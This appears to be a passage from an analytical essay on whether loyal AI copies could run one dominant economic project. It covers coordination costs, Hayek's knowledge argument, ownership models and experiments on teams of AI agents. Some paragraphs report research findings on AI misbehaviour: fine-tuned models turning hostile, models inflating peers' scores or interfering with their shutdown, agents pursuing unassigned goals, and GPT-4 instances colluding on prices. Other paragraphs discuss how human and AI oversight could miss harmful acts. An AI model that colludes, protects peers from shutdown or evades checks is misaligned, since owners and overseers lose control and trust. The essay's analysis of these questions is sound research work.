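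Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for human-level AI that people could align with a particular person, but he thought it left out some costs. Copies would still know different things, and sharing that knowledge would take effort. When Shah worked in large companies, his problem was that the company's plan, to the extent it had one, was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he wanted something different from the company. Loyal AI workers might have the same difficulty.

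Dai thought these costs were much smaller than the ones that come from differing values, and Shah became more inclined to agree. Dai still had some doubts, because Hanson had said that even people whose values match perfectly can coordinate badly, as the engineers behind Apollo 13's oxygen tank did. The manufacturing data tend to support Dai, since they show no clear penalty for extra layers of management, but the measures are too crude to settle which kind of cost is larger in general.

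Shah also disagreed about what would follow. He expected antitrust law to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful, so he worried mainly about governments. But he doubted that efficiency would decide the outcome between governments, because a country with a less efficient economy does not go bankrupt and disappear. Dai answered that such a country would still lose military and diplomatic power relative to other countries. He admitted that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to beat markets, also on theoretical grounds, and called this a cautionary tale.

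The Soviet experience is limited evidence against Dai, because much of what went wrong there came from agency costs, such as hoarded information and flattering figures, which copies of a loyal AI would avoid. But it also suggests that the transition would be difficult. Officials today would have as much to lose from a plan to put one AI in charge of production as the Soviet ministries had from OGAS. Their resistance would itself be an agency cost, and a leader would have to overcome it before AI copies could remove such costs.

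### Whether copies of one model share aims

Dai assumes that the AI workers are aligned and stay aligned while doing different jobs. Two copies begin with the same weights, but one may spend months designing batteries while the other negotiates with suppliers. Each has its own instructions and notes about what has happened. If a manager tells each copy to get the best results for its own project, and the projects share a pool of chips, each has a reason to exaggerate how many it needs. This would be an influence cost in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, even though the copies have identical weights and each is doing exactly as it was told. The manager could tell them to serve the whole company instead, but then each would need to know much more about the rest of the company.

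Further training can also make versions of a model diverge. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. A retrained model is not strictly a copy, but Patel expects firms to specialise their AI workers heavily, and a firm that does this by training them cannot assume that their aims will stay the same.

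Such changes may spread from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. If a project's AI workers learn from one another's output, a common origin could therefore help keep their aims aligned, but it could also let an unnoticed fault spread from one worker to the others.

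Anthropic's second report on Project Vend (December 2025), in which Claude ran small shops, describes an early case of one instance managing another. The company added an AI chief executive, also based on Claude, to restrain a shopkeeper that kept giving customers discounts. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two had no obvious conflict of interest, but the chief executive was a poor check on the shopkeeper because it had much the same weakness for pleasing customers.

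There is also evidence of AI agents siding with one another against the people in charge. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models in staged tests inflated another agent's evaluation score or interfered with its shutdown, without being asked to protect it. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

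Copies can cooperate even when their instructions make them competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had instances of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The instances settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging any messages. If a project gave each division its own profit target, as Hanson's scheme seems to require, the AI managers might learn to compete less with one another at head office's expense.

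These findings are decent evidence that instances of one model can coordinate with little overhead, but much weaker evidence that they will do so on their owner's behalf. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small or artificial settings. Nobody has yet observed copies running a large company for years, which is where any slow divergence would show.

### The cost of human checking

As long as owners can't be sure that their AI is aligned, they will want people to check its work, and running more copies doesn't provide more human checkers. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, and people check everything, the project can produce at most ten times what the same people could have produced by themselves, however many copies it runs.

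Checking one piece in a hundred raises the limit to 1,000 times. Any single harmful act then has a 99% chance of getting through, and the copies would have to commit 69 of them before the chance of catching at least one reached 50%. These spot checks are fine for waste and sloppiness, where the owner can tolerate many small losses, but they are much less useful against an act the owner could not tolerate even once.

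Automatic tests are cheaper than people, but they miss things that people care about. METR reported in 2026 that the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote those changes, so newer agents may do better.

A project could also have AI check AI, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Using a different kind of model as the checker should help, but a weaker one will miss more errors, and an equally capable one may have to come from a competitor.

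Checking becomes a diseconomy of scale only if good checkers become scarce, or if managing them becomes harder as their number grows. Otherwise, a project that doubles its output and its checkers pays the same for checking per unit as before. If a million AI copies each do one person's work, and people check a tenth of that work in a tenth of the time it would take a person to do it, the project needs 10,000 full-time checkers. These employees would have careers and opinions of their own, and somebody would have to supervise them too.

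## Judging whether one centre could direct everything

Suppose a project had overcome both kinds of cost, so that instructions reached every AI copy intact and every copy wanted what its owner wanted. Somebody would still have to decide how many lorries the copies should build, which fields they should plant with maize, and whether a particular café should open an hour earlier. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no single decision-maker could do this well, in his writing about central planning by governments.

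### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever has all the facts needed to work out the best use of an economy's resources, though someone who did could work it out by logic alone. Many of the facts are local. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. The facts also keep changing, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change. Many of the facts also "cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and a decision may depend on those differences. A ministry's figures might show 500 tonnes of coal in a region without showing that half of it is cut off by a flooded river.

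Hayek concluded that people on the spot have to make the decisions. They can learn the little they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having heard of the mine. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that, in Hayek's view, markets also produce information that did not exist before. Nobody knows how many people will pay $9 for a new kind of sandwich until somebody tries to sell it.

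Some of Hayek's followers make the stronger claim that AI cannot make central planning work. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI can collect information but not "contextual knowledge", the economist Lynne Kiesling's term for knowledge that includes skills people cannot put into words and knowledge that arises only while somebody is acting in a particular situation. This argument is persuasive for a computer that only reads reports, but less so for AI agents that run shops and negotiate with suppliers, because they could pick up contextual knowledge the way people do.

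Hayek also conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best available scientific knowledge. AI research depends heavily on this kind of knowledge, so his argument is much weaker against a project to develop one decisive technology than against one to produce half of everything.

His essay was part of what economists call the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that if the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and planners cannot tell which way of making something is cheapest. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. Supporters of planning later found new hope in computers. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange came to see the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", and the designers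 of OGAS had similar ambitions. But a faster computer only helps with the calculation, and Hayek had asked how the facts would get into the computer.

### A model of central and local ownership

Hitzig and Brynjolfsson think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it lets a headquarters process more information and turns local know-how into data that the headquarters can own. Their model is about who should own the parts of a business, such as the branches of a café chain.

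A headquarters deals with *N* cafés, each with its own manager. Managers can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café will make more of this effort, because she can still earn something from it if she falls out with headquarters. Whether central ownership does better anyway depends on three more quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs several cafés together.
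- α is local autonomy, the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could still get without headquarters. (It is unrelated to the α in Williamson's model of control loss.)
- *K* is capacity, the number of cafés whose affairs headquarters can actually process.

The parties divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. It pays each of them the average of what they would add if everyone joined the business in a random order. The comparison then goes as follows:

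1. Half the time, a manager joins before headquarters does. Her effort is worth α if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't, so local ownership is worth α/2 more per café.
2. With probability Φ = (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)), she joins after headquarters but is not the last to join. Her effort is worth 1 under local ownership. Under central ownership it is worth λ if her café is among the *K* that headquarters can process, and nothing if it isn't.
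3. The rest of the time she joins last, and her effort is worth the same either way.

Across all the cafés, central ownership gives managers more reason to make an effort if *K*Φλ is greater than *N*(Φ + α/2). This simplifies to

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The table shows how large λ has to be when α is 0.5.

| Cafés, *N* | Capacity, *K* | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15.1 |
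| 100 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 |

With λ at 2, a headquarters with enough processing capacity for ten cafés passes the test for a chain of ten but falls far short for a chain of 100. This resembles Coase's boundary of the firm, here set by that capacity. If AI raises *K* as fast as the business grows, the boundary disappears.

The threshold of 15.1 is so high partly because the model treats a manager's work with headquarters as worthless whenever headquarters owns her café but cannot process it. A real head office with too much to do would probably let 90 of its cafés run independently. Within the model, central ownership always does better above the threshold, but it can also do better below it, because the threshold doesn't account for the extra reason headquarters has to invest when it owns everything.

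Even with unlimited capacity, central ownership is not better for every business. The threshold never falls below 1 + α, so with α at 0.5, joint direction must raise the value of effort by at least 50%. Such a gain is plausible for a chip factory and its suppliers, but much less so for hairdressers in Lima and fish farms in Norway. The model also applies one value of λ to every combination of assets, so it cannot show how the gain changes as a company spreads into unrelated work. The model is about who should own particular assets, and a large λ in one industry is little evidence of anyone's share of world output.

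But loyal AI managers would change the comparison. In the model, local ownership is useful only because it gives managers an incentive to work hard, which a loyal copy would not need. A project could own every café and put a copy in charge of each. The copies would use local knowledge to make decisions, as Hayek recommended, but they would all have the same owner. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect local decisions than to expect many owners.

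### Which way the knowledge moves

Hitzig and Brynjolfsson show that if a café manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, she should own the café, because it is useless to headquarters without that knowledge. AI changes this by making the knowledge transferable. Their example is Walmart's head office, which can now learn from sales data what Hayek's shopkeeper knew about local stock and tastes.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's paper, that knowledge could also move from headquarters to the local units. He points out that a franchise's manual already sets out many of the local decisions, while headquarters often has the unwritten know-how, about marketing and supply chains for instance. A café owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might not need a franchise. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson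 accept that this could happen, but they still expect central ownership to win where the units depend heavily on one another.

Much of this disagreement is about who will have access to the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson give no specific reason why it wouldn't. He is probably right that small firms would gain a lot if several companies sell similar models. But if one project keeps the best model to itself, a café owner could use only what that project chose to sell her.

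### Evidence from retailing

Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's most vivid evidence is from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and head-office staff, rather than store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much.

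The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson's earlier research also found that companies that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

This is good evidence that making information easier to gather can move decisions to the centre, but retailing is relatively easy to centralise because the goods are standard and the till records every sale. Walmart's planners also rely on thousands of independent manufacturers, who decide for themselves how to make what Walmart sells. Cheaper transport and bulk buying would have helped large chains even if store managers had kept all their old powers.

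### What might keep decisions local

Hitzig and Brynjolfsson discuss several forces that would keep some decisions local. One is that AI systems learn from records, and rare situations leave few. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a condition that hardly ever appears in the training data. They expect this human advantage to shrink as AI learns to generalise from fewer examples.

Reed (2026) is less optimistic in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that for most jobs, people have written down descriptions and advice but not the steps of the work, and that learning efficiently from examples doesn't help when there are none. He doubts that simulation could supply the missing data, because the data depend on how customers and competitors will react, which nobody knows beforehand. An AI company would have to deploy its models in the economy and persuade its customers to share the results.

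Some of those customers may refuse. In a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines says that people acquire productive knowledge through their work and hold it "privately", so a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble as a central planner. A hospital or a shipbuilder that understood the value of its records could charge a lot for them. But a project that could not buy the knowledge might enter the industry and acquire it by doing the work. Reed himself suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time. His argument therefore suggests slower growth, but doesn't imply any limit on a project's final size.

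Signal delay is a more permanent obstacle, because no improvement in AI can make a signal travel faster than light. Trading firms put their computers next to the exchange to reduce this delay, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. The same limit applies over much shorter distances inside data centres. The delay matters more as AI gets faster, because a faster system could do more work in the time it spends waiting. But this too is only a reason to make decisions locally, since the trading firm still owns the computer at the exchange.

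Incomplete contracts are another obstacle. Better AI would foresee more of what an agreement should cover, but Hitzig and Brynjolfsson note that AI systems would also create new situations for one another, so the problem may not shrink. It also isn't clear that incomplete contracts favour having many owners. *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois, 2026) reviews a line of economic theory in which owners are needed because contracts are incomplete and someone must have the right to decide what they leave out.

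The law could keep many owners in business even if central ownership were more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge to a better-informed machine. These barriers don't depend on what AI can do, so better AI would not directly weaken them. A project could weaken them indirectly by becoming rich enough to influence governments, a danger Hitzig and Brynjolfsson raise when discussing lobbying.

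### Profit and loss as an outside test

A centre with all the data it wanted might still make bad plans and not notice. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses this problem in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Like Coase, he starts from the fact that companies mostly run internally on plans rather than prices. As computers improve, companies plan on a larger scale, with millions of variables for a fleet of cars or a data centre.

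Gwern argues that internal planning works because a company must eventually make a profit or go bankrupt. A company can judge its staff by any target it likes, such as daily users, and managers can check such targets quickly, but the targets may be the wrong ones. Bankruptcy is a very crude test because it reflects the combined result of millions of decisions, often years late, and doesn't identify the bad ones. But the test comes from outside, so the company can't escape it by choosing a more flattering target.

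Gwern also asks why the best companies have not taken over everything. Evolution needs variation, selection and copying. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot copy themselves faithfully. A division that leaves a brilliant company may have none of its parent's brilliance. Good management therefore spreads slowly, and Gwern thinks each company eventually grows to a size it can't handle, always far smaller than the whole economy. He somewhat overstates the difficulty of copying, because chains such as McDonald's copy their restaurants very successfully. But they copy a routine, and the judgement needed to design a new one is harder to reproduce.

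AI might remove this limit because owners can copy AI workers, a point Dwarkesh Patel stresses in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). A project could duplicate its best division, including everything the managers knew. The copy would lack the original's customers, suppliers and reputation, and what the managers knew about one city might be wrong in another. It would still be much more faithful than any copy a human company can make of itself. Rivals with similar AI could also copy their best divisions.

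A project has fewer outside prices to check its own costs against as it absorbs its market. Suppose its mill makes steel for $700 a tonne while independent mills sell it for $600. The managers can see that they are wasting $100 a tonne, and they can close the mill. If the project buys every steel mill, iron mine and power station, they lose that comparison. The $700 figure also becomes doubtful, because it now depends on internal charges for ore and electricity that somebody at the project chose. An outsider who believes he can make steel for $500 would have to buy his ore from the project, so he may never get to prove it.

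Davidson makes the same point using the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a company can plan internally only because outside markets supply prices. A company that absorbed those markets would have Mises's problem. Langlois adds that corporations answer to outside investors, who can sell their shares when they lose confidence in the managers. A project that could pay for everything from its own income would not have to worry much about those investors.

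But a project would lose the test gradually. If it produced half of world output, it would still see outside prices for anything other firms also made, and its customers could still spend their money elsewhere. It would lose more information by taking over whole industries, as Reed imagines, than by taking half of each. The argument therefore casts much more doubt on whether one project could run the entire economy well than on whether it could reach the 50% that would make it dominant.

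### Whether a project could test itself

A project could try to create its own competition. It could run several steel divisions with different methods, let each set its own prices, and close the ones that did badly. It could also test different products on randomly chosen groups of customers, which would produce some of the new information that Acemoglu describes.

Gwern gives an example from AI training of how this might work. DeepMind researchers trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. During a match, an agent learned quickly from points for things like capturing a flag, but it could collect plenty of points while its team lost. After each set of matches, the training method therefore replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, changing, among other things, how much each agent valued different kinds of points. A single project thus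 used the slower feedback from match results to correct the faster feedback from points.

However, the rules of the game determined who had won, so the researchers could not change the result. A company's head office can influence the outcome, because it decides what each division pays for electricity, which results count and how long a failing division may continue. Loyal copies would not lobby head office, but it could still protect an idea it favoured. The divisions might also be too alike for competition between them to test much, or they might avoid competing, as the copies of GPT-4 did when they set prices.

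Internal competition also reduces the savings from being one organisation. Three divisions that design rival lorries need three sets of designs, just as three companies would. The project could share discoveries among them more easily than separate companies could, but if it shared everything immediately, the divisions would soon become alike. Existing companies have made little use of such competition. Gwern finds that technology companies have only limited internal markets and show little sign of wanting more.

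Competition within a project does not test the judgement of the people or the AI at the top. In a competitive market, an owner with poor judgement eventually loses money to owners with better judgement, but the owner of a project with no serious competitors could repeat the same mistake for a long time. The project would be wasteful but would not necessarily fail. Gwern notes that a large company like Sears can take decades to fail even when it has competitors.

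## Reading the experiments on teams of AI agents

Until recently, anyone who wanted to know how well AI copies would coordinate had to argue from human organisations. Researchers can now test this by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents. Their findings seem to conflict. Some teams do much worse than a single agent, while one team kept improving as it grew to a thousand agents. Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters held different things fixed.

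Suppose one agent spends eight hours on a report, and then eight agents try the same job together. If each of the eight works for one hour, the team uses no more computation than the single agent did, and it does better only if the gains from dividing the work exceed the coordination costs. If each works for eight hours, the team uses eight times the computation, and it would be surprising if it didn't do better. Experiments that fix total computation therefore come closer to testing for diseconomies of scale. Those that fix elapsed time show how much a developer can gain by paying for more computation, which may matter more to a project that is racing its rivals.

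The result also depends on the single-agent baseline, the score that one agent reaches without a team. If that agent already scores 90%, a team can gain only 10 points, and if it gives up early, any team will look good. The task matters too, because a team helps more when its agents can usefully divide the work, as they can when searching eight archives but not when choosing the moves in one chess game.

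### Teams with the same budget as one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. Members of a decentralised team debated with one another, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. Every version had the same prompts, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The paper tested 260 combinations of these designs with nine models and six sets of tasks.

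| Tasks | One agent's score | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all the tasks and designs, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

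The financial tasks divided well among agents, but the crafting tasks did not. In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In one crafting task, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks. A centralised team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up much of its budget on messages.

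Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents lower scores once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results include exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Decentralised teams raised the score on office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line jobs, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. The threshold comes from dividing one regression coefficient (0.040) by another (0.236). The smaller coefficient could easily be zero or three times as large, and the larger one is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the similarity of results on the same set of tasks. It is reasonable to conclude that strong agents tend to gain less from a team, but 45% is a very rough figure.

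The result that looks worst for a large AI project is about how much work teams need. Counting each step of reasoning and response as a turn, Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for a team of *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Kim and colleagues fitted their formula for the number of turns to averages for a few designs with about four agents at most, so it mixes up the effects of size and design. Three agents, for example, took 11.4 turns if they worked independently and 26.1 if they debated. The formula implies that ten agents would take 157 turns in total, whereas a single agent took 7.2 in the experiments. Doubling a large team would multiply its total turns by 2^1.724, or about 3.3, so each agent would take about 65% more. In an organisation of a million agents, each would need about 60,000 turns. Coordination costs would make such an organisation hopeless if the formula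 held at that size.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated from records of the agents' work how much extra work mistakes caused. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% of tasks for independent teams, 54% for centralised teams and 53% for single agents. Having an orchestrator check the work seems to help, but the independent teams were easy to beat because nobody compared their agents' answers.

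When Kim and colleagues tested their full formula for performance on combinations they had left out, it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. A simpler version, using just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so their detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at picking the best design, which it did for 87% of the combinations left out, but those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks.

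### Why tokens per agent are not a measure of output

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, seem to have found an ideal team size. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. On most of the eight tasks, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent.

The total number of tokens kept rising, though. In an invented example, a team of any size uses 640,000 tokens on a specification. Each agent uses another 10,000, and messages add 10,000 times the square of the number of agents.

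| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| 8 | 1,360,000 | 170,000 |
| 32 | 11,200,000 | 350,000 |

The team of eight has the lowest cost per agent, mainly because its agents share the cost of one specification. Adding idle agents would also lower the cost per agent. If all three teams build the same shop, the single agent does it for half of what the team of eight costs.

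Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens per agent do not measure the quality of the work or how long it takes. They then designed a team of specialists who communicate mostly through a coordinator. This team roughly matched existing designs on quality and total tokens but took longer, so it provides little evidence that structure makes large teams more efficient.

Total tokens are a better measure of cost, as long as the baseline is clear. Anthropic built a research feature in which one agent plans the work and creates others to search in parallel. It reported that such systems used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about four times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues cite the 15-fold figure, which compares a team with a chat rather than with a single agent.

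### Hundreds of agents on one program

Companies have tried much larger teams, with looser controls. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on a single program. At first all the agents had equal status. They chose tasks from a shared file, and a lock stopped two of them from changing it at once. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or crashed while holding it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, so coordination wasted 85% to 90% of what they could have done. The agents had nothing to gain by holding on to the lock, so this was, like the explosion on Apollo 13, a coordination failure among workers who presumably all wanted the same thing.

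Cursor then let agents read the file freely, and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed the queue, but the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. In a human company, this would look like an agency cost, caused by employees protecting their careers. The agents had no careers to protect, so the same behaviour can evidently have other causes.

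The company had more success with a hierarchy. Planners studied the program and created tasks, and they could appoint sub-planners for parts of it. Each worker handled only its own task, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that combined the workers' changes and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delay than it prevented. With the hierarchy, hundreds of workers could change the same program with few conflicts. In about a week they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code.

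The browser's quality was doubtful. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Lin's, noted that the code was first published without build instructions and was failing its own automatic checks. After Cursor fixed this, he got the browser running. It displayed pages legibly but with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. He was still impressed, because he had not expected a browser like this until 2029. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, quotes Cursor's chief executive saying it "kind of works", and describes the project as buggy, incomplete and expensive.

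Cursor's account is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work on one program without stalling. It does little to show how much adding agents helps, because Cursor did not report what ten agents, or one, would have built for the same money. A million lines of code can also be a sign of waste. Lin says the company's agents used trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million.

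The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini ran a smaller project in early 2026, in which sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents coordinated through lock files, without an orchestrator. This worked while there were many separate faults to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, every agent ran into the same bug, and they overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of Linux, so that each agent could test its own compiler on a different part. Whether a task can be divided therefore depends partly on the person who sets it, but someone has to notice the problem and work out how to split the task.

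### A thousand agents in six hours

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the return to adding agents more directly. It used the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a test in which agents receive a working program without its source code and must write one that behaves the same way. One of the five tasks was to reproduce pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The agents all ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each team had six hours and no internet access. Hidden tests then scored the result.

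Agensh has no orchestrator. Each agent announces which part it is taking on, builds it, compares it with the original program, merges it into the shared code and chooses another part. Agents post short notes on a noticeboard about what they have learned, including approaches that failed.

| Task | Agents | Tests passed | Percentage points gained per added agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 1 | 19.31% | |
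| Average of five | 8 | 20.68% | 0.20 |
| Average of five | 32 | 26.52% | 0.24 |
| Average of five | 128 | 28.78% | 0.02 |
| Pandoc | 1 | 33.89% | |
| Pandoc | 128 | 50.94% | 0.13 |
| Pandoc | 1,024 | 55.06% | 0.005 |

Returns per agent fell very steeply in the largest teams. On pandoc, each of the last 896 agents added about a thirtieth as much as each of the 127 added before them. Measured by doublings, the decline is gentler, from an average of 2.4 points per doubling up to 128 agents to 1.4 points after that. (The slight rise between 8 and 32 agents in the table may be noise, since it rests on five tasks.)

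Zhan and colleagues started their agents one at a time, so the last of the 1,024 joined about an hour and three-quarters after the first. The team of agents therefore worked roughly 4,800 agent-hours, about 800 times as many as the single agent, and passed 1.6 times as many tests. The project's score still rose, although Brooks's law might lead one to expect so many late arrivals to hold it back.

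Coordination costs are only one possible reason for the falling returns. The tests still unsolved at 50% may be harder than those a single agent can pass. The team may also have been too big for the job, since the original pandoc has about 104,000 lines of code, or roughly 100 for each of 1,024 agents. Separating these explanations would require running a single agent for the same 4,800 hours, or 200 days.

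That figure also shows that a developer might want such a wasteful team for its speed. With 128 agents, the rebuilt pandoc passed more than 30% of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of the agents had started. A team of 32 reached that level by the one-hour check and a team of eight by the 90-minute check, while a single agent had not reached it after two hours.

These results do not contradict Kim and colleagues, who concluded that a fixed token budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents. In their experiment, the whole team shared only a few pages' worth of tokens, so each new agent left less for the others, and explaining the job to several agents could use up much of the total. Each agent in Agensh had its own budget, and hours to make up for the time it spent reading about the project.

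Agensh could not grow to a million agents in its present form, because it sends every new note to every agent. Most notes are capped at 100 characters, or about 25 tokens. One note from each of 1,024 agents comes to about 26,000 tokens, a tenth of what each agent could read at once. With 10,000 agents, a single round of notes would take up nearly all of it. A larger organisation would have to decide who reads what, and it would probably end up with hubs or layers of management again.

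### Training agents to work together

Most of these teams relied on written instructions to get their agents to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that this approach was unlikely to last. The agents were all like the newcomers in *The Mythical Man-Month*, and a team that had practised working together might waste less effort.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Avalon-M1* by training a medium-sized model to act as both a chief executive and the specialists it hires, up to eight at a time. All the agents share the same weights. After each attempt, the training method reinforces or discourages every agent's actions based on the team's total result, without trying to work out how much each agent contributed. A specialist is therefore rewarded as much for helping a colleague as for doing well itself. Deadlines give the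 team a reason to work in parallel.

By the end of training, coordination took 12% of working time in a team with one specialist and 30% in a team with eight. Zarov and colleagues compared this with two simple formulas for a team of *n* agents, in which each link between two agents takes a fraction *c* of an agent's time:

- If everyone deals with everyone else, coordination takes *c*(*n* − 1) of each agent's time.
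- If communication follows a reporting tree, it takes 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n* on average.

Setting *c* at 12% makes both formulas fit the smallest team, a chief executive and one specialist. For nine agents, the first formula then gives 96% and the second gives 21%. The actual figure was 30%, much closer to the second formula, the one for a tree. That leaves the nine agents with the equivalent of 6.3 agents' time for other work.

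The teams communicated more as training went on, and the tokens they used each hour to review one another's work roughly tripled. Early in training, teams on software projects usually gave each agent a different component of the program. Later, they more often had one lead engineer write the core of the program while others tested and reviewed it. Coordination took up only 6.5% of the lead's actions, compared with 31% of its colleagues'. Brooks had recommended a similar "surgical team" for human programmers. So the agents partly learned to avoid coordination costs by dividing the central work less.

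There is some evidence that training made teamwork more worthwhile. On 16 benchmarks, using an eight-specialist team instead of a single agent raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points on average. The same arrangement lowered the score of Nemotron 3 Super, which other developers had trained from the same base model, by 2.7 points. But Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron may have had trouble with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation. They also did not train a single agent with the same amount of computation, so they can't tell how much the collective reward contributed.

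The gain from coordination itself was small. Zarov and colleagues made one agent keep working until it had used as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. On the tasks where the team had done better than an ordinary single agent, this agent recovered about four-fifths of the team's advantage. When eight agents worked separately and a ninth chose the best answer, they did less than a point worse than the team on average. An independent team with even a simple way of choosing between answers is therefore a much stronger baseline than the one Kim and colleagues tested.

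The team's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time that the single agent needed to use the same number of tokens, and in under 60% of the time of the separate agents. On a difficult set of mathematical proofs, the team took 48 minutes per problem and the single agent 132. (These times are calculations from standard processing speeds.)

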